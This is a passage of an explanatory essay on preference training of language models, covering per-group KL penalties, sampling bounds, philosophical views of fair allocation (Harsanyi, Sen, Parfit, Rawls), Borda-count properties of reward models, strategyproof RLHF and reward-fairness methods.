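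The improvement on the hardest prompts was modest. After 1,000 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model still failed every attempt on 3,596 of the 17,917 training prompts, compared with 3,793 under ordinary GRPO. It solved 598 more prompts on every attempt.

Li and colleagues' stated objective has no KL term, so their method allocates effort without limiting how far the model moves. If a KL penalty were added, extra samples would make learning from a hard prompt faster and more reliable but wouldn't change the ideal answer. Lowering β, the weight on the penalty, would change the ideal answer but might have no effect if the model never samples a good one. A group whose requests the model rarely handles well might need both extra samples and a lower β.

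### Prompts, samples and labels

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about samples. They study how accurately a developer can estimate the training objective from n prompts with K answers each. Their bound on the sampling error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

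If the total number of answers, nK, is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when K is 1, or one answer per prompt. One answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives a bound about half as large as eight answers to each of 125 prompts. If reading a new prompt takes more effort than writing another answer, the best K is the ratio of the two efforts raised to the power 2/3, so a ratio of 8 gives four answers per prompt.

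This rule is for measuring performance across a varied set of prompts, so it supports covering many kinds of request when checking whether a group has benefited. It doesn't apply to GRPO, which needs several answers to each prompt.

Tang and colleagues give no formula for how many preference labels to buy, but their bound connects labels with movement. The error from an imperfect reward model is at most

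$$C\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where L is the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution, and χ² measures how far the trained model has moved from that distribution. Suppose the reward model learned from the reference model's answers to a prompt with two equally likely answers. If the trained model always gives one of them, C rises from 1 to 1.41, so L would have to halve to keep the same bound. If the reference model gave that answer only 1% of the time, L would have to fall by a factor of 100. People whose preferred answers were rare at the start may therefore need much better reward data before it is safe to let the model move far for them, and lowering their β does nothing to supply it.

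### Changing one penalty at a time

None of these experiments changes the penalty for one group or task in a shared model and reports the resulting KL on all the others. Dierking and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm, but they vary the penalty for a whole run. Tencent changed both the penalty and the data between stages.

A direct test would be to train one model on several slices, such as coding, general chat, Norwegian and safety, with the same β for all of them, then repeat the training with β halved for coding alone. The data and the number of samples would stay the same. Researchers would report each slice's performance and KL from the reference model in both versions. They would also need several runs of each version and some slices that were absent from training.

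The result could be a ratio of the extra movement on another slice to the extra movement on coding. In the brevity example, coding moved a further 0.09 nats and comfort messages a further 0.03, so the ratio is one third. If the ratio were near zero on every other slice, with no loss of performance, developers could set penalties slice by slice. If it were large, they would have to judge each β by its effect on everyone, or use separate adapters. Repeating the test with extra coding samples instead of a lower β would show whether the extra samples affect other slices in the same way.

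## What counts as a fair share of adaptation

Experiments could measure who gains and who loses when a developer lowers one group's penalty, but not whether the result is fair. A developer who wants to treat groups equally has to decide what to make equal, such as how far the model moves for each group, how much learning signal each group gets, how much each group gains over the reference model, or how well the finished model serves each group.

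### Four kinds of equality

Suppose two groups of the same size send different prompts, each with two possible answers. Everyone in a group values one answer at 1 and the other at 0. The reference model gives the well-served group its preferred answer 80% of the time and the badly served group 40% of the time. The developer can move the model 0.1 nats on average, and the groups' prompts don't interact. "Learning signal" means how much training raises the log-odds of the preferred answer. Each cell lists the well-served group first.

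| Rule | β | Gets preferred answer | Gain (points) | Movement (nats) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | 80%, 40% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 60.0% |
| Equal movement | 0.61, 1.11 | 95%, 62% | 15, 22 | 0.10, 0.10 | 78.8% |
| Equal learning signal | 0.92, 0.92 | 92%, 66% | 12, 26 | 0.06, 0.14 | 79.3% |
| Equal gain | 0.45, 1.42 | 97%, 57% | 17, 17 | 0.14, 0.06 | 77.4% |
| Equal satisfaction | negative, 0.86 | 68%, 68% | −12, 28 | 0.04, 0.16 | 68.1% |
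| Worst-served group first | infinite, 0.76 | 80%, 71% | 0, 31 | 0, 0.20 | 75.6% |

Equal movement and equal gain both favour the group that started ahead, although they sound neutral. Equal movement shrinks the well-served group's lead only from 40 points to 33, and it requires a β almost twice as high for the badly served group. Since a separate β works like a group weight, this amounts to counting the well-served group's reward 1.8 times as heavily. Equal gain counts it 3.2 times as heavily, because raising a group from 80% to 97% takes more than twice as many nats as raising one from 40% to 57%.

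Equal learning signal matches a common β here only because both groups have the same reward gap between their two answers.

Training can equalize satisfaction only if the well-served group loses 12 points, which would require optimizing against that group's reward. Philosophers call the objection to reaching equality this way the levelling-down objection. The allocation in the last row leaves the worst-served group better off than exact equality does, and it harms nobody.

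### The utilitarian average

The economist John Harsanyi argued for maximising average utility. He held that someone judging a society impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being any person in it. According to a 1955 passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a rational judge in that position would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. In preference training, this argument supports a shared β and an equal weight for everyone's utility.

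Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, points out that maximising a sum is a kind of equality. If people share a cake and each extra slice adds less utility than the one before, the total is highest when one more crumb would add the same utility for everyone. Similarly, using the same β for all users and tasks equalises the reward that one more nat of KL divergence would add for each.

Sen objects that maximising the sum of utilities ignores how well off people are overall. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as someone who is very easily pleased. Maximising the sum gives the disabled person less income, so that person is worse off both because they have less income and because they get less utility from it. The narrow-gap group in the earlier example was in this position under a common β.

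Sen doesn't claim that the worse-off person always gains less from an extra unit. In the table above, the badly served group gains more per nat, so a common β gives it 71% of the movement. But if the reference model had given that group its answer only 5% of the time, a common β with the same allowance would have taken the better-served group to 94% and the badly served group to only 18%. Whether maximizing the average helps people who start behind depends on how much they gain per nat.

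### Priority to the worse off

In the lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit separates two reasons for accepting a smaller total in exchange for a better distribution. One is that equality between people matters, and the other is that people who are worse off should have priority. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy states the second idea as the claim that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but then argues that the view fails.

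Priority avoids levelling down, since making the well-served group worse off benefits nobody. It can also lower average satisfaction very little. The α = 1 rule from earlier, which adds up the logarithms of the groups' satisfaction, makes each group's β proportional to how well the finished model serves it. With the same allowance of nats, the groups reach 91% and 68% satisfaction, and the average is 79.2%, compared with 79.3% under a common β. But the preference data doesn't show how much priority to give.

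The max-min rule gives the worst off absolute priority. People often attribute it to the philosopher John Rawls, but he applied it to "primary goods" such as liberties, opportunities and income, not to utility. Sen criticises the utility version, including a refinement that breaks ties by the next-worst-off person's utility. For two people, the rule ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 4 and 1, and also above 10 and 1. Neither the size of the sacrifice nor the number of people who make it affects the ranking.

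Sen cites a proof that anyone who accepts the rule for conflicts between two people must accept it for any number, even when a million people would lose. The proof assumes that the rule must rank every possible set of utilities and must compare any two outcomes using only the utilities in them. A developer who thinks numbers should matter therefore needs a different rule, such as one that adds up logarithms or sets a minimum for each group.

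### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

All these rules require comparing people, but in different ways. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a utilitarian has to compare differences in utility, such as whether one person gains more from an answer than another does. A max-min rule requires comparing levels of utility to find who is worst off.

Preference pairs don't separate how much more a person values one answer from how sharply they choose between answers. Suppose two people each pick their favourite of two answers 91% of the time. The first might value it 1 point more than the alternative and have a choice sharpness of 2.3, while the second might value it only half a point more but choose twice as sharply. The reward model would give both the same margin, which overstates the second person's stake by a factor of two relative to the first's.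 This has the same effect on training as halving the second person's β.

Gölz and colleagues note that asking one person the same questions many times would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant. If everyone had the same known choice sharpness, this would be enough for a utilitarian rule but not for a max-min rule, because identifying who is worst off requires knowing the missing constants.

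Some developers standardise rewards within each group so that every group's rewards have the same spread, as Personalized GRPO does. Sen discusses a similar move in economics, where the analyst scales each person's utility so that equal units have equal social importance. This makes utilitarianism hard to dispute, but only because the analyst already settled the moral question when choosing the scale.

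Harsanyi thinks sceptics exaggerate the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. People make such comparisons whenever they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. Harsanyi's method is to estimate how anyone with a given upbringing, temperament and set of tastes would feel in a given situation. By this standard, a wrong answer about a drug dose clearly matters more than an unwanted bullet point. But Harsanyi expects the most serious errors when judging people from very different cultures, and these are often the people for whom a developer would consider a separate penalty.

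### What the model lets people do

Sen instead proposes looking at people's basic capabilities, or what they are able to do, such as move about, feed themselves and take part in the life of their community. Rawls's primary goods are only means to these things, and people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. Sen calls the focus on goods a kind of "fetishism". The same criticism applies to equal nats or equal numbers of preference pairs, since neither measures what a group gets from them.

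Satisfaction can mislead too. In Sen's example, a disabled person with a cheerful disposition or low expectations may be as happy as anyone else and still need help getting around. Likewise, people who are used to poor answers in their own language may give good ratings to a model that often fails them. If satisfaction determined each group's share, these users would get less adaptation because of their low expectations.

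A developer following Sen would measure whether people can do certain things with the model, such as understand a tenancy agreement or get a correct answer to a question in their own dialect. The developer would then lower β or collect more data where success rates were low. But someone must choose the tasks and weigh them against each other, and Sen accepts that the weights will depend on the society. Many uses of a chatbot, such as writing a birthday poem, don't fit such a list, and Sen offers capabilities only as a partial guide.

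### Equal influence and fair procedure

Another approach is to divide influence over the model regardless of results. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that this can call for some randomness in automated decisions. If all claims are equally strong, this favors giving each answer in proportion to how many people support it. If one group has more at stake, it should get more influence than its share of the population, so this approach also faces the problem of comparing stakes.

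A fair share of adaptation could be counted per prompt or per person. Ordinary training averages over prompts. If 20% of users send 60% of the prompts, each prompt from the other users needs six times the weight of a prompt from the heavy users to give both groups equal influence per person. A utilitarian might accept the ordinary average, since each good answer does some good whoever asked for it.

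*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* sets a procedural standard that training should preserve distinct preferences. This standard supports using separate rewards, or group weights that don't depend on the number of labels. But it doesn't determine how large those weights should be, and a procedure that keeps every group's preferences distinct could still serve one group badly.

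Ordinary reward learning already contains a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the proof. Call an answer's Borda score the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly drawn alternative. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

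where z is a random alternative. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the rewards rank answers exactly as the Borda scores do. This is the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century, which favours answers that many people find acceptable over ones that divide opinion.

Other voting methods can give different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options. Four people rank them A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B and two C-B-A. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, picks A. A third method finds the majority winner of each pair, drops the narrowest result that creates a cycle, and picks B.

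The choice of answers to compare can also change the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and someone adds a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins an average of 70%, because it beats its copy every time and A 40% of the time. The reward model would therefore rank B first. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models readily produce such near-duplicates, so a view that appears in many of the sampled answers can gain influence even if no more people support it.

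### Preferences with a weaker claim

The max-min rule gives bad results if every preference counts. A model that refuses to help make weapons serves people who want to make them very badly, so a developer who treated them as a group would give their reward the most weight. The developer therefore has to decide which preferences count before looking for the worst-served group.

Rawls gives a reason to exclude some preferences. People who enjoy seeing others with less freedom have no claim to that enjoyment, because it is "wrong in itself". Sen replies that we needn't go that far. We can ignore such pleasures or give them less weight, and doing either means accepting that satisfaction isn't the only thing that matters. In training, this means removing the harmful part of the reward rather than raising β for everyone who holds such a preference, which would also make their ordinary requests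 go worse.

Preferences based on false beliefs need different handling. Someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds may prefer an answer that agrees, even though they most want to get better. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes revealed preferences from ideal preferences, interests and values, and this person's choice of answer shows only their revealed preference. But correcting people's feedback is risky. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind a correction correspond to anything real, and warn that developers could use corrections to remove feedback they find inconvenient. Checking answers against evidence is easier to defend than guessing what a group would want if it were better informed.

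Tastes can also be expensive. Sen describes people who need champagne and caviar to reach the satisfaction that others get from a sandwich and a beer. A max-min rule based on utility would give them more, whereas Rawls would hold them responsible for their own ends. Preferences that the reference model rarely satisfies take more nats to satisfy, but how many more depends mostly on which texts the model learned from. Singlish speakers didn't choose to need more nats, so Rawls's argument seems weak for them. It is stronger for someone who wants every answer in rhyme, especially if a line in the prompt would be enough to get it.

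Some people are affected by answers they don't rate. When a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, the answer affects the tenant, who contributes no ratings. Conitzer and colleagues recommend starting from everyone an AI system affects, and having others represent those who can't give feedback, such as small children and animals. Changing a group's β can't represent these people, because it only changes how strongly training follows rewards that already exist.

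### Exaggerating to gain influence

If feedback determines who gets what, people have a reason to distort it. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Giving it 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the score that person wanted, but leaves the median at 6.

Users can also exaggerate their preferences when they choose between pairs of responses. Someone who would honestly pick the shorter answer 60% of the time could pick it 95% of the time instead. A reward model fitted to that person's choices would learn a margin of 2.94 instead of 0.41, and training with the same β for every user would move the policy much further for them.

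Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, give labellers a reason to misreport when each wants to steer the final model towards their own reward. For a method that maximises average welfare, they construct a case in which one dishonest labeller ruins the result. The labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about, and so gains far more influence over the features that do matter.

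Training methods that make honesty every labeller's best strategy can serve labellers poorly on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no such method with k labellers can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare. With ten labellers, that means at most a tenth of the optimum in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter gives terrible results when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and so does choosing between two options when both are bad.

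They also propose a partial remedy, which fits a separate reward to each labeller, as a set of weights on known features, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. A labeller's potential gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. This guarantee assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as brevity and thoroughness.

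A median also gives a minority less influence than an average does. If 80% of people put a weight of +1 on brevity and 20% put −1, the average is 0.6 and the median is 1. The median protects the majority from one person's exaggeration because it stays the same however many people disagree, as long as they are fewer than half.

### Fairness between rewards

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats preference training as a problem of allocating resources. The researchers observe that a reward model can score one kind of data much higher than another. Their reward model scored answers in the "helpful" part of Anthropic's HH dataset higher than those in the "harmless" part. They worry that training on such rewards will make a model more helpful while neglecting harmlessness.

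In their framework, the resource is reward and each preference pair receives a share a_i, equal to its reward margin. They measure fairness with a formula from research on computer networks:

$$f_\tau(a) = \mathrm{sign}(1-\tau)\left[\sum_i\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}\right)^{1-\tau}\right]^{1/\tau}$$

At τ = −1, their usual setting, this is the number of pairs n multiplied by Jain's index, which is

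$$J(a) = \frac{(\sum_i a_i)^2}{n\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The index is 1 when all margins are equal and 1/n when only one of the n pairs has a nonzero margin. For two pairs with margins of 3 and 1, it is 0.8.

The first method adds α times the fairness score to the usual training objective, with α typically 0.1. The second multiplies the usual loss by the fairness score raised to a power γ. As written in the paper, this loss falls when the margins become less equal if γ is positive, so it promotes fairness only if γ is negative.

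The reward models trained this way gave the two kinds of data more similar scores and were about as accurate as the ordinary one (73.6% and 74.0% on HH, compared with 73.8%). Ouyang and colleagues also applied both methods to DPO. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is an existing method designed only to stop models from writing longer answers.

| Training | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
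|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| R-DPO | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| DPO, fairness added | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| DPO, fairness multiplied | 21.1% | 19.7% |

Both methods beat plain DPO but did about as well as R-DPO, so part of the benefit may come from limiting answer length. Ouyang and colleagues say their models wrote better and shorter answers than DPO's.

They state that their "fairness" differs from social bias. Their fair reward models did give more similar scores to sentences with more and less stereotyping, but the fairness still applies to pieces of data. If 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B on every prompt, every pooled margin is the same and Jain's index is 1, even if the trained model almost never gives the minority what it wants. Equalising margins can also erase real differences between questions in how strongly people feel or how widely they agree.

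A developer could apply Jain's index to groups of people instead, but would still have to choose what to measure. In the table of invented numbers, the index for satisfaction is 0.90 under the reference model, 1 when both groups are at 68%, and 0.997 when they are at 80% and 71%. Levelling down therefore raises the score, because the index is higher when both groups are at 68% even though both are less satisfied. If the developer measured movement, the equal-movement row would score highest.

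### Who should decide

Developers now make most of these choices, often without presenting them as moral ones. Raters supply the comparisons, but the developer decides whom to recruit, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Conitzer and colleagues note that much past work hired raters through crowdsourcing platforms and contractors. They suggest drawing a representative sample instead, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They also question whether everyone's feedback should always count equally, since some raters know more than others.

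Letting users decide for themselves would avoid some of these conflicts. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. But separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, may conflict with each other, and don't suit an institution that needs a single system for everyone, such as a national government. A user's own choice also can't settle how the model should treat third parties.

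A model can also show disagreement instead of resolving it. Halpern and colleagues list several options from work on pluralistic alignment, which includes a 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and others. A system could present a range of reasonable answers, write a statement that people with different views could accept, match its answer to the user's stated preference, or sample from several models trained on different views. Presenting a range suits a question about abortion better than a request for a short poem, and it still requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable.

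Collecting more opinions may not make the result legitimate. According to a summary by the research group MINT, its members Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in a 2025 paper that where people reasonably disagree about morality, crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all fail to give morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), similarly object that goals such as "helpful, honest and harmless" are incomplete and rest on the wrong kind of justification. They see alignment as treating people's claims fairly. In another essay, Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to its effects on the worst off.

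Most people couldn't say what β should be, but they could discuss the results it produces. In the example with two groups, an assembly might decide that everyone should get the answer they want at least 70% of the time. Engineers could then find the penalties that meet this minimum while lowering the average as little as possible. With the same allowance of nats, the groups would end at 87% and 70%, and the average would fall from 79.3% to 78.4%. The assembly would also need a say in which groups to list and which preferences to exclude, because either choice could change the result more than the minimum does.
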